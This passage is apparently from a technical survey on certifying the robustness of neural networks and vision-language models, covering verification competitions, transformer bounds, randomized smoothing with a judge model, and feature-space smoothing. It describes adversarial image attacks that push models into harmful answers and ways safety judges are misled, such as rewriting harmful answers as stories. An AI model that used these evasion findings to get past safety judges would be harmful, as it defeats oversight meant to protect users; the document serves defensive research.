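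*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports current results from an annual contest for verification tools. The paper includes six image classifiers produced with recent certified training, which combines Gowal's objective with training on attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten categories, the best classifier for changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel correctly labels 83.5% of the original pictures and has certificates for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 levels, the classifiers correctly label under 58% and have certificates for about 35%. On 64 × 64 pictures in 200 categories, the figures are about 42% and 28% for changes of a single level.

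Smoothing certifies far fewer than 8 levels on full-size photographs, but these pictures are tiny, and the classifier gets more than four in ten of them wrong even without an attack. Even on these purpose-built networks, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each. The bigger difficulty for a general vision-language model is that certified training has to change the weights, whereas smoothing can be applied to an existing model.

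### What the best tools could verify in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 contest. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, each time by a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, a tool whose developers built it with the coding agent Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

The contest included a convolutional network that classifies full-size photographs and has 138 million parameters, which sounds close to the size of a modern image encoder. The questions about this network ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. One set of image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary, and the two leading tools settled 20 of its 21 questions. The best tool settled 38 of the 60 questions about the six robust classifiers, a set chosen to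 include hard questions.

The contest's two vision transformers are much smaller, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, and most vision-language models use one as their image encoder. The designers deliberately made the contest's two networks shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to bound. The networks are about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the task is to prove that they are robust to changes of one brightness level per pixel.

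The contest has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and thirteen tools took part a year later. But the contest's vision transformers still date from 2023, and the default encoder of Qwen3-VL is more than 5,000 times the size of the larger of the two. None of the verification work described in this section certifies a CLIP encoder, the widely used kind trained to match pictures with captions.

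A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from a single early-stage tool with a known bug, and α,β-CROWN gave only one. LeCates and Wu point out that leading tools compute in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

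### Why transformers are harder

A transformer's attention layers decide how much each token draws on the others. For each token the layer computes a query vector q, and it compares this with a key vector k for every token it can attend to. The comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},$$

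where d_k is the length of the vectors. The output is an average of further vectors, called values, weighted by the a_j. A layer runs several such computations in parallel, each called a head.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If a query value q and a key value k are both equal to some x between −1 and 1, their product is x², which is never negative. Interval bounds ignore the fact that q and k are equal, so they give a range of −1 to 1. Each attention score is a sum of many such products (64 in GPT-2, a language model from 2019), so the bounds can miss many of these dependencies.

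Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the difficulty comes from these products rather than from softmax. The exact worst case for a head can be computed efficiently if the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, but the problem becomes NP-hard, with as few as two tokens, if the query varies too. Ataei also shows that methods like CROWN do badly because they bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases, even when no single input produces all of them. On the heads of GPT-2, a certificate that treats the operations jointly was typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's. Each such certificate covers the output of one head in one direction, so many would have to be combined to guarantee anything about the model's answer.

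Softmax causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Suppose the limits for three attention weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.1, so if the first is 0.5, the second is at most 0.4.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the input bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero, the computed output bounds can be enormous. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that plain intervals gave ranges about 10¹⁵ wide at this step, in a model with only 4.4 million parameters. In fact, before the final learned scaling, no entry of a normalised vector of length d can exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is under 28 for GPT-2. The paper's method uses this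 limit and the rule that attention weights sum to 1. It also uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent products of the shared unknowns and so keep much of the structure of the query-key products.

### How far the GPT-2 certificates go

With these tools, Zhang, Huang and colleagues verified the next-token prediction of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. For each test input, they tried to show that the model's top choice stays ahead of every other token in its 50,257-token vocabulary. They assumed an attacker can change every entry of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, by a small amount.

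Passing zonotopes through the layers one after another did not work. Already in the second layer, the method could not certify for a single case which token a head attends to most. They therefore treat the stack of layers as one function and approximate it as linear around the original input, with a remainder to cover the error. They do this for the 20 highest-scoring tokens. For the rest of the vocabulary they use a cruder limit, based on how far the model's final internal vector can move. A check takes about 22 seconds per input. The results for 50 inputs at each size of change were:

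| Largest change to any embedding entry | Verified | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Most of the drop in the last row comes from the cruder limit. The check against the top 20 tokens alone succeeds for 90%.

The remainder is an estimate, not a proven limit. A proof would need the largest error of the linear approximation over all permitted changes. The method samples a few dozen random points at most, takes the largest error it finds, and multiplies it by a safety factor. It estimates the movement of the final vector in the same way. An earlier version used a safety factor of 1.5, and attacks overturned two of its GPT-2 certificates. The factor is now 2, and attacks have found no further contradictions in 450 checks, 150 of them on GPT-2.

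That is good evidence, but it is still a test rather than a proof. Smoothing also relies on random samples, but its Clopper-Pearson limit has a stated error probability, and this remainder has none. Zhang, Huang and colleagues defend the remainder by pointing to a formula that gives a proven limit. On a small four-layer transformer, their estimate was never more than 1.33% of the value from the formula. A number far below a valid upper limit can also be below the true error, so this doesn't settle whether the remainder is large enough. The comparison mainly shows that requiring a proof would make the remainder for that small transformer at least 75 times larger.

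For GPT-2, only the results about attention in the first layer are fully analytic. With changes of up to 0.001, the method proves that a head keeps attending most to the same token in 70.2% of cases. Attacks failed to change that token in 72.7% of cases, so the method misses at most 2.5% of cases. In the second layer, where the remainder enters the calculation, the corresponding figures are 47.9% and 78.1%.

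The same paper reports results for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, but only for attention in the second layer, not the model's output. For changes of up to 0.0005, the method certifies 41.1% of cases, compared with an upper estimate of 90.9% from random sampling and attacks. For changes of up to 0.001, these figures fall to 13.5% and 83.1%. The test used three inputs of eight tokens each and took about 2,700 seconds per input.

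The permitted changes are also very small. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary of another model, BERT-tiny, so the share for GPT-2 may differ. If it is similar, no certificate covers replacing even one word, and someone who can only type text cannot make the changes that the certificates do cover. Small shifts are a realistic attack on a vision-language model, because the vectors that its connector produces from an image vary continuously and need not match any word, but GPT-2 takes no images.

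These methods may later handle larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that works towards verifying large GPT models. Another approach is to simplify the model enough to prove something about it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a mechanism in GPT-2 that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, then verifies the program's behaviour over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2. It is hard to see how to do the same for refusal, because nobody has a short program that could replace the mechanism behind it.

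### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Verifying a network with CROWN takes far more memory than running it, because CROWN stores large matrices of coefficients as well as the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this memory load between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models.

Tensor parallelism splits the weights and coefficients across GPUs, which cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. In deeper networks, computing CROWN's intermediate limits would require the GPUs to exchange data constantly, so the implementation computes those limits with plain intervals instead. The final limits were practically unchanged for a network with two layers, but they changed by about 2.5 to 6 with four layers and by about 750 to 790 with six. They remain valid, but limits as loose as those for six layers are unlikely to prove anything.

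Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs, and each GPU assembles a layer's full weights just before use. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those computed without sharding, but peak memory falls by only 34% to 39%. During branch and bound, most of the memory goes to α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, which this method does not split. More GPUs therefore help with networks slightly too big for one GPU, but they do not stop the bounds from getting looser with depth. The flagship Qwen3-VL model is about 1,900 times the size of GPT-2 small.

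### What such a method could say about refusal

If these methods scaled to a vision-language model, they could bound the score of every possible next token for a given harmful request, over all permitted changes to the image. If the lower bound for "Sorry" were above the upper bound for every other token, the model would provably rank "Sorry" first under any of those changes.

This proof would cover one step of generation. If the system always picks the top token, every permitted picture leads to "Sorry", so one can add that word to the text and verify the next token in the same way. A refusal of 20 tokens takes 20 proofs, which together guarantee its exact wording. The method fails at any token where two wordings of the refusal are nearly tied.

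If the system samples its tokens at random, being ranked first is not enough, and one needs a lower limit on the probability of the refusal token r:

$$p_r\ \ge\ \frac{e^{l_r}}{e^{l_r}+\sum_{c\ne r}e^{u_c}},$$

where l_r is the lower limit on its score and u_c is the upper limit for another token c. A large vocabulary makes this demanding. Suppose the method proves that the refusal token leads each of GPT-2's other 50,256 tokens by 10 points, and nothing more. The guaranteed probability is only about 30%, because tens of thousands of tiny possible probabilities add up. With a lead of 20 points it is 99.99%. The limits for successive steps then have to be multiplied, so a guarantee of 99% at each of 20 steps gives 82% for the whole refusal.

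None of the verification work described in this section certifies refusal. The closest is safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark of classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that recognise inputs such as requests for medical advice or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Another model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's creators generate variations of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers. The task is to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The creators suggest using verified classifiers of this kind as filters for larger systems. The proof starts after the conversion into numbers, so a new paraphrase that lands outside the box has no guarantee, even if it means the same thing.

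## How can a guarantee about labels be carried over to generated answers?

Bounding a refusal token by token would fix its exact wording, but for safety the answer only has to stay harmless, however the model phrases it. Randomized smoothing can handle this looser property because it needs only a function that takes a noisy picture and returns one of a few labels. Seferis and colleagues build this function by letting a vision-language model answer as usual and having a judge label the answer. Seferis had outlined the approach earlier in 2025 in a workshop paper, *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*.

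### Turning answers into votes

Suppose a user sends a picture and asks how to rob a bank. The procedure keeps the text fixed and makes n copies of the picture, each with its own Gaussian noise. The model writes a complete answer to each copy, and the judge, a second language model, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The number of harmless labels gives a Clopper-Pearson lower limit and a certified radius, exactly as for a classifier.

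If F is the vision-language model, t the request and J the judge, the base model in this construction is

$$h(x)=J\big(F(x,t)\big).$$

The existing proof assumes nothing about the base model, so it also covers h, including the second model inside it. If σ is 0.5 and the lower bound on the harmless share is 0.99, no change to the picture with an l2 norm below 1.16 can make "harmful" the majority label.

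The guarantee covers only the judge's labels, so a judge that labelled everything harmless would give every request the largest possible radius. The judge's accuracy matters once someone treats the label as a fact about the answer.

Chen and colleagues describe the same construction for language models in general, and note that J could check other properties, such as correct code or valid mathematics. They certify safety filters rather than generated answers, because their certificates against changes to text are too weak to guarantee that a generated answer is very likely to be safe.

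In the experiments of Seferis and colleagues, the judge reads only the answer, without the request or the picture, so it can miss harm that depends on context. "Yes, you can eat that one" looks harmless by itself, but it could kill someone who has just photographed a death cap. One could also show the judge the request and the noisy picture. The proof would still hold, since everything the judge sees would still be part of h.

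### Robot actions and answers with the same meaning

Some models take a camera image and an instruction and output an action for a robot. Seferis and colleagues give the example of Stretch 3, a service robot with commands such as "base-forward", "base-stop" and "gripper-open". If the model always outputs a command from a fixed list, the commands can serve as labels. If it sometimes misspells them, a simple correction step is enough to fix the errors.

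The robot can carry out whichever command wins the vote, so the certificate covers what the robot does. But it covers only one decision about one image, and a robot makes many decisions in a minute, with a new vote needed for each new image. Smoothing will also certify a dangerous command if the model chooses it reliably, such as "base-forward" at the top of a staircase.

The paper's most general version groups answers by meaning. The algorithm keeps a list of answers and uses the judge to check whether each new answer means the same as one already listed. If it does, the listed answer gets another vote, and if not, the new answer joins the list with one vote. At the end, the algorithm returns the answer with the most votes.

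This approach would work well for the death cap question. If the model identifies the mushroom correctly on 90% of the noisy copies, the certificate guarantees that the correct identification will still get the most votes after small changes to the photograph. A request for a poem about the photograph would probably get no certificate, because the poems would all differ and no group would reach half the votes.

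The proof is less complete for this version. The theorem covers two types of answer, and Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more types straightforward. But their algorithm picks the largest group and estimates its share from the same votes, which tends to make the estimate too high when there are many groups. The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because a judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. A simple solution to both problems is to choose a reference answer from a first batch, as Cohen and colleagues do with labels, and then count how many fresh answers match it.

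### The experiment with LLaVA

The experiments test only the version with harmful and harmless answers. The main experiment uses LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion, as the judge. The 40 harmful requests come from Qi and colleagues and include the bank robbery and a post arguing that the earth is flat. Seferis and colleagues set σ to 0.5 and α to 0.001 and used up to 10,000 noisy copies per request.

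For most requests, the share of harmless answers was close to 1. With the most samples, the average certified radius was similar to the radii earlier work had found for image classifiers. Smoothing therefore works about as well on a model that writes text as on one that outputs labels, at least for requests the model tends to refuse.

The paper also derives a law for how the radius depends on the number of samples. With fewer samples, the Clopper-Pearson limit lies further below the observed share, by about z√(p(1 − p)/n), and the radius shrinks with it. Here p is the share of harmless answers and z is a constant set by α, about 3.29 when α is 0.001. The proportion of the radius lost is roughly similar for typical values of p, which leads to a single formula:

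$$\frac{R(n)}{R(\infty)}\approx 1-1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt n}.$$

The formula predicts that 100 samples give 56% of the radius that 1,000 samples give, and 49% of the radius that 10,000 give. The measured averages were about 60% and 50%. The formula also held at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, with the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and with pictures of illegal or unethical activities from the MM-SafetyBench collection.

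The law is still only a rule of thumb, because the formula behind the constant 1.64 gives about 1.3 when 90% of the answers are harmless and about 2.5 when 70% are. This doesn't invalidate any certificate, because each one uses the Clopper-Pearson limit itself. The law mainly helps people decide how many samples to draw. Cutting the samples from 10,000 to 100 halved the average radius, but reduced the share of requests certified at a given radius by only about 15% on average.

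The paper plots results for four requests. One got no certificate of harmlessness, because the model mostly complied with it when given noisy pictures. More samples would not have helped, because smoothing can show that a refusal is stable but can't make the base model refuse.

The noise itself may make compliance more likely. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) gave three models prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with and without Gaussian noise on the accompanying picture. With noise at σ = 0.1, one-fifth of the level used in the smoothing experiment, the share of toxic answers rose from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2, and from 57.7% to 60.1% for LLaVA 1.5, the predecessor of the model in the smoothing experiment.

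Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the image encoders on safety examples with noisy pictures (σ of at most 0.15), which lowered MiniGPT-4's rate on noisy pictures to 16.5%. Its rate on clean pictures also fell, to 16.0%, so much of the improvement probably came from the safety examples rather than the noise. Still, the gap between the two rates almost disappeared, so the same training with stronger noise might make more requests certifiable.

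Seferis and colleagues name two main limits of their work. They certify changes to the picture but not to the text, because they know of no equivalent of Gaussian noise for prompts, so rewording the bank robbery request means repeating the certification. They also accept the threat models of earlier smoothing work, such as a limit on l2 distance, and concede that these leave out many things an attacker could do.

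### When the judge is wrong

To turn labels into facts about answers, one has to know how often the judge errs. Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels any answer, harmful or harmless, with the same probability e. If p is the true share of harmless answers, the share labelled harmless is q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

If q is 0.9 and e is 0.05, p is about 0.944. At σ = 0.5, the correction raises the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.80. The radius grows because, when most answers are harmless, symmetric errors turn more harmless answers into "harmful" votes than the reverse, so the raw vote q understates the true share p. The paper therefore concludes that one can ignore the judge's errors as long as e is below one half, because the uncorrected radius is then never too large.

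This conclusion depends on the symmetry of the judge's errors. Suppose a model gives 35 harmless and 45 harmful answers to 80 noisy copies, and the judge's only mistakes are to label 20% of the harmful answers, or 9 of them, harmless. "Harmless" then wins with 44 of 80 votes, or 55%, although only 44% of the answers are harmless. The judge is wrong about 11% of all the answers, far below the limit of one half, yet the majority verdict is false, and taking more samples would only increase the statistical confidence in it.

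The general formula needs two error rates, a miss rate m for harmful answers and a false-alarm rate a for harmless ones:

$$p=\frac{q-m}{1-a-m}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which goes back to 1978, for any score that comes from a judge. When m and a are equal, it reduces to the formula with a single e. For a certificate, one can avoid estimating a, because false alarms only make the vote look worse than it is. The true share of harmful answers is then at most

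$$1-p\ \le\ \frac{1-q}{1-m}.$$

In words, one divides the share of "harmful" votes by the fraction of harmful answers that the judge catches. If the judge catches one in four, every answer it flags may stand for four harmful ones. For a lower limit of 0.9 on the "harmless" vote and σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Harmful answers the judge catches | True harmful share, at most | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
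| 100% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.42 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 50% | none |

Real judges can be at the bad end of this table. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on answers that four models gave to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the harmful answers. Six of them wrongly flagged only 3% to 15% of the safe ones, so their errors were far from symmetric. Llama Guard 4, for example, missed 57% of the harmful answers but labelled 82% of all answers correctly, so it would easily pass the test of being wrong less than half the time.

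Some of these misses reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. The benchmark's policy treats even an accurate translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe. Other models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts checked a portion. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found much better results for some judges on 100 human-labelled answers. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful ones there, compared with 77% in the Chinese test. ShieldGemma missed 50% and wrongly flagged 10%. A judge evidently has no fixed miss rate to put into the formula, because the rate depends heavily on the answers.

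A judge's accuracy even depends on the style of the answers. When Eiras and colleagues had harmful answers rewritten as stories, the miss rate of a judge from the HarmBench benchmark rose from 12% to 36%, although people still considered the answers just as harmful. They also tried three alterations meant to mislead judges. Two got every harmful answer past WildGuard, while the third had no effect on it.

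A panel of judges doesn't solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human-checked labels on answers to attacks, and finds them barely better than chance on average. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The study includes only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. These are difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

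Gemma 2 may well have done better than any of these judges on LLaVA's answers, many of which were presumably plain refusals. Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to be nearly perfect at this task, but they give no measured error rate for Gemma 2. Measuring that rate requires human labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are needed to estimate the true share to within five percentage points. The chance that the measurement is wrong also adds to α.

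### Whether an attacker can exploit the judge

An attacker who can influence the answers can try to make the judge miss more of them. Whether this breaks the certificate depends on which picture the system votes on.

If the original picture is certified before any attack, the judge labels only answers to noisy copies of that picture. A valid limit on the judge's miss rate for those answers then gives a valid limit on the true share of harmless answers. The smoothing proof extends the limit on the harmless share to every picture in the ball without using the judge again, so misleading the judge later does not affect the guarantee.

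A deployed system, however, usually receives the picture after the attack. The judge then labels answers that the attacker has influenced, so its miss rate may be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary answers. Smoothing still limits the damage if the attacked picture stays close to an ordinary one. For example, if 1% of the noisy copies of the original picture lead to a harmful answer that the judge misses, and σ is 0.5, an attack of l2 size 0.5 can raise that share to about 9% at most. But the system never receives the original picture, so it cannot check that the share was 1%.

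### A majority is a low bar

Even with a perfect judge, the usual certificate guarantees only that more than half of the answers stay harmless. That is enough for a classifier, which outputs the winning label and discards the other votes. But a chatbot sends the user a single answer, so nearly half of its answers could be harmful at the edge of the certified radius without violating the guarantee.

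Raising τ, the required share of harmless answers, makes the guarantee stricter. The radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), the same formula as for a safety filter's detection threshold. The table shows the radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 in the best case, where a perfect judge labels every sampled answer harmless.

| Noisy copies | Over 50% harmless | Over 90% | Over 99% | Over 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
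| 100 | 0.75 | 0.11 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.59 | 0.07 | none |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Requiring 99% of answers to be harmless, rather than a majority, cuts the certified radius at 10,000 samples from 1.60 to 0.44. With 100 samples there is no certificate, because even 100 harmless answers in a row prove only that the harmless share is above 93.3%. Even for the unaltered picture, certifying 99% takes at least 688 samples, all with harmless answers, and certifying 99.9% takes at least 6,905. The savings in samples from the radius law therefore apply to majority verdicts and mostly disappear when the guarantee has to cover individual answers.

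A judge that misses harmful answers reduces these figures further, but only moderately when the vote is unanimous. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the radius for 99% at 10,000 samples falls from 0.44 to 0.33.

### Which answer does the user receive?

The vote produces only a verdict, and the system still has to send the user an answer. Seferis and colleagues don't specify which answer it should send after a "harmless" verdict, so a developer would have to decide, and that decision determines how much the certificate guarantees about the answer the user receives.

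When the verdict is "harmless", the system could return the model's answer for the picture as received, without added noise. This gives the clearest answers but no guarantee, because that answer was not counted in the vote. An attack often depends on precise pixel values that noise can disrupt, so the model may refuse on nearly all the noisy copies, which produces a "harmless" verdict, but comply on the attacked picture without noise.

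If the system instead picks a noisy copy at random and sends the model's answer to it, the guarantee applies to what the user reads. The chance that this answer is harmless is the certified share, so the relevant columns are those for 99% and 99.9%. The drawback is that the model has to describe or discuss a very grainy picture.

The system could also choose at random among the answers that the judge labelled harmless. In the example with 80 answers, the judge would label 44 harmless, but 9 of those would be harmful, so the user would still get a harmful answer about 20% of the time. Here the judge provides most of the protection. If it caught every harmful answer, the system could check a single answer and skip the vote.

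For refusals, a better option is to have the judge label each answer "refusal" or "not a refusal". If "refusal" wins the vote, the system sends a standard refusal that its developers wrote in advance. Every picture within the certified radius then leads to that same text, apart from the small risk of sampling error. A bare majority is enough, because the system sends none of the answers that lost the vote. The judge's mistakes don't weaken the guarantee either. If it mistakes compliance for refusal, the system at worst refuses a request it would otherwise have answered.

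This design fits the case that Seferis and colleagues consider most important, in which a system refuses a harmful request and should keep refusing however an attacker alters the picture. The model and the judge in effect act as a safety filter for the input. The guarantee covers only requests that the model already refuses on most noisy copies, and the user gets a stock reply instead of an explanation or a safer alternative. When the system does answer, the user still receives generated text, and a majority verdict of "harmless" allows nearly half of such texts to be harmful.

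## Does certifying the image encoder protect the answer?

Each vote in a judge-based certificate requires the vision-language model to generate a complete answer, which takes a lot of computation. But the attacker changes only the picture, which first passes through the much smaller image encoder. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*, therefore smooth only the encoder. They prove that a small change to a picture has a limited effect on its features, the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. The proof doesn't extend to the answer, although one would expect the language model to give nearly the same answer if it receives nearly the same features.

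### Averaging features instead of counting votes

Feature vectors have no majority label, so Feature-space Smoothing, as the method is called, takes their average. If f is the encoder, with its output scaled to length 1, the smoothed encoder is

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb E\,[f(x+\varepsilon)],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The method compares two feature vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A picture's Gaussian robustness score is the average similarity between the features of its noisy copies and its clean features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

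$$S(x)=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb E\,[\cos(f(x+\varepsilon),f(x))]\big).$$

This score plays the part that the vote share p_A plays in ordinary smoothing. Each noisy copy gets a mark between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no vote, but the worst case is still a half-space. So a change δ can lower the average mark to Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖/σ) at worst, and undoing the rescaling gives the theorem:

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x))-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)-1.$$

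If σ is 0.5 and the score is 0.95, the cosine similarity is at least 0.48 after an attack of l2 size 0.5. For any attack smaller than 0.49, the similarity stays above 0.5, which means the angle stays below 60 degrees.

Ordinary encoders score poorly because noise disturbs their features. Xia and colleagues add a module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster (the Purifier and Smoothness Mapper in the paper's first version). A diffusion model first removes noise from the image, as in denoised smoothing, and a small network then corrects the encoder's features. Training pulls the features of noisy copies towards those of the clean image and keeps their overall statistics normal, so that the language model can still use them. The module leaves the encoder and the language model unchanged.

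The certified similarities below are averages over 500 ImageNet photographs, for a CLIP encoder with σ = 0.5.

| l2 size of the attack | CLIP alone | With the booster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.586 | 0.873 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | −0.132 | 0.409 |

The average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5 rises from 0.33 to 0.69. These figures are based on 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The paper, when comparing the method with ordinary smoothing, describes a lower confidence limit for the vote share but none for the score. Without one, the radius is strictly an estimate. Adding a standard margin for sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality with α = 0.001) would fix this with only a small loss, lowering a score of 0.95 to about 0.93 and the radius in the worked example from 0.49 to 0.41.

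### Where stable features do guarantee the output

Whether a similarity of 0.7 is enough depends on how the rest of the system uses the features. This is easy to work out for CLIP, which also turns each candidate label into a vector, for example from the text "a photo of a dog", and chooses the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The score is a fixed multiple of that similarity, as *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) notes, so the boundary between two labels is flat.

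One can therefore calculate how similar a vector on the boundary can be to the clean features. If the clean features have similarity a_y to the winning label and a_k to a competitor, and the two labels have similarity ρ to each other, the answer is

$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The label cannot change as long as the certified similarity is above γ for every competitor. When one caption clearly wins (similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, with ρ = 0.1), γ is 0.85. When two similar captions are nearly tied (0.30 and 0.25, with ρ = 0.8), γ is 0.997, so even a small movement of the features could change the label.

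Using the SigLIP 2 encoder with σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues certify the correct label for 81.3% of ImageNet test pictures against attacks of l2 size 0.5, compared with 80.9% for ordinary smoothing. When the same encoder has to match COCO photographs to their captions, the certified figure is only 7.1%. Noise explains some of the difference, since the caption figure is just 43.9% even at an attack size of zero. But they also find that many COCO captions are close competitors, which makes γ high.

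Earlier work certified CLIP's labels by ordinary smoothing and tried to speed up the process. CLIP users can write new labels at any time, and each new wording creates a classifier that needs its own certificate. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) first tried to reuse the certificate of an earlier wording in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. If the old and new classifiers disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new classifier's radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). This saved little time because the classifiers often disagreed too much. Even wordings whose vectors had a similarity above 0.98 could have very different values of p_A.

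Storing the encoder's output for all 100,000 noisy copies worked. A new wording then needs only a comparison with the stored vectors, which gives the same certificate in 1.44 seconds instead of 67. An even faster variant replaces the stored vectors with a bell-curve approximation, but it sometimes overstated the radius. Nirala and colleagues correct for this by lowering p_A by 1%, but they say the result is not a proof. Storing the encoder's output would help much less with generated answers, because the language model would still have to write a new answer for every stored copy.

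CLIP's simple geometry also allows certificates against changes of meaning. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) rotate the feature vector of a gyoza picture towards the text "a photo of triangular gyoza". They calculate that the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the rotation and then becomes "samosa". The calculation is exact for that path, but the features of a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may not lie on it. The guarantee again covers a label chosen by comparing vectors.

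### The tests on LLaVA are not certificates

To see what smoothing does for generated text, Xia and colleagues put their smoothed encoder into two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, and attacked them. The attacker had access to the encoder and the booster and could change every pixel value by up to 16 of 255 levels. In captioning and classification, the goal was to make the model describe or name something else of the attacker's choosing. In multiple-choice science questions, it was to make the model pick "None of the above". The results for LLaVA under FOA, the strongest of three attacks, were:

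| Task | Attack succeeds: original | Attack succeeds: smoothed | Correct under attack: original | Correct under attack: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 94% | 6% | 1% | 65% |
| Classification | 81% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 87.2% |
| Science questions | 22% | 0% | 22% | 43% |

The same attack's success rate on OpenFlamingo's captions fell about as much, from 87% to 1%. Smoothing also left LLaVA's accuracy on unattacked pictures almost unchanged. But when the attacker could change pixels by 32 levels, the attack on LLaVA's classification succeeded 24.2% of the time, and only 35.2% of the answers were correct.

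The theorem doesn't explain these good results. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 16 levels is an attack of l2 size 24. The tests used σ = 0.25, where the average certified radius for CLIP with the booster was 0.38, less than a sixtieth of the attack's size. The theorem is also about the exact average over noisy copies, but the tested system averaged only 8 copies to save time, and that average can by chance fall below the certified similarity.

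So this evidence is empirical. Xia and colleagues ran the three attacks in their original configurations, which were not designed for a smoothed encoder. A tailored attack might do better, as tailored attacks have against many earlier defences.

Feature similarity alone can also be a poor guide to whether a system will answer correctly. Xia and colleagues compared their smoothed encoder with TeCoA, an encoder that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures. In classification under FOA, the similarity between attacked and clean features was 0.626 for TeCoA and 0.600 for the smoothed encoder. Yet LLaVA was right 29.0% of the time with TeCoA and 87.2% with the smoothed encoder. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on attacked pictures had shifted TeCoA's features away from those the language model was adapted to.

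### The language model is the missing step

A proof about the answer requires a limit on how much the language model's output can change when the features change. This limit is usually a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The constant is known for CLIP because its scores are fixed multiples of a similarity, but the difficulty of the proof lies in finding one for a language model.

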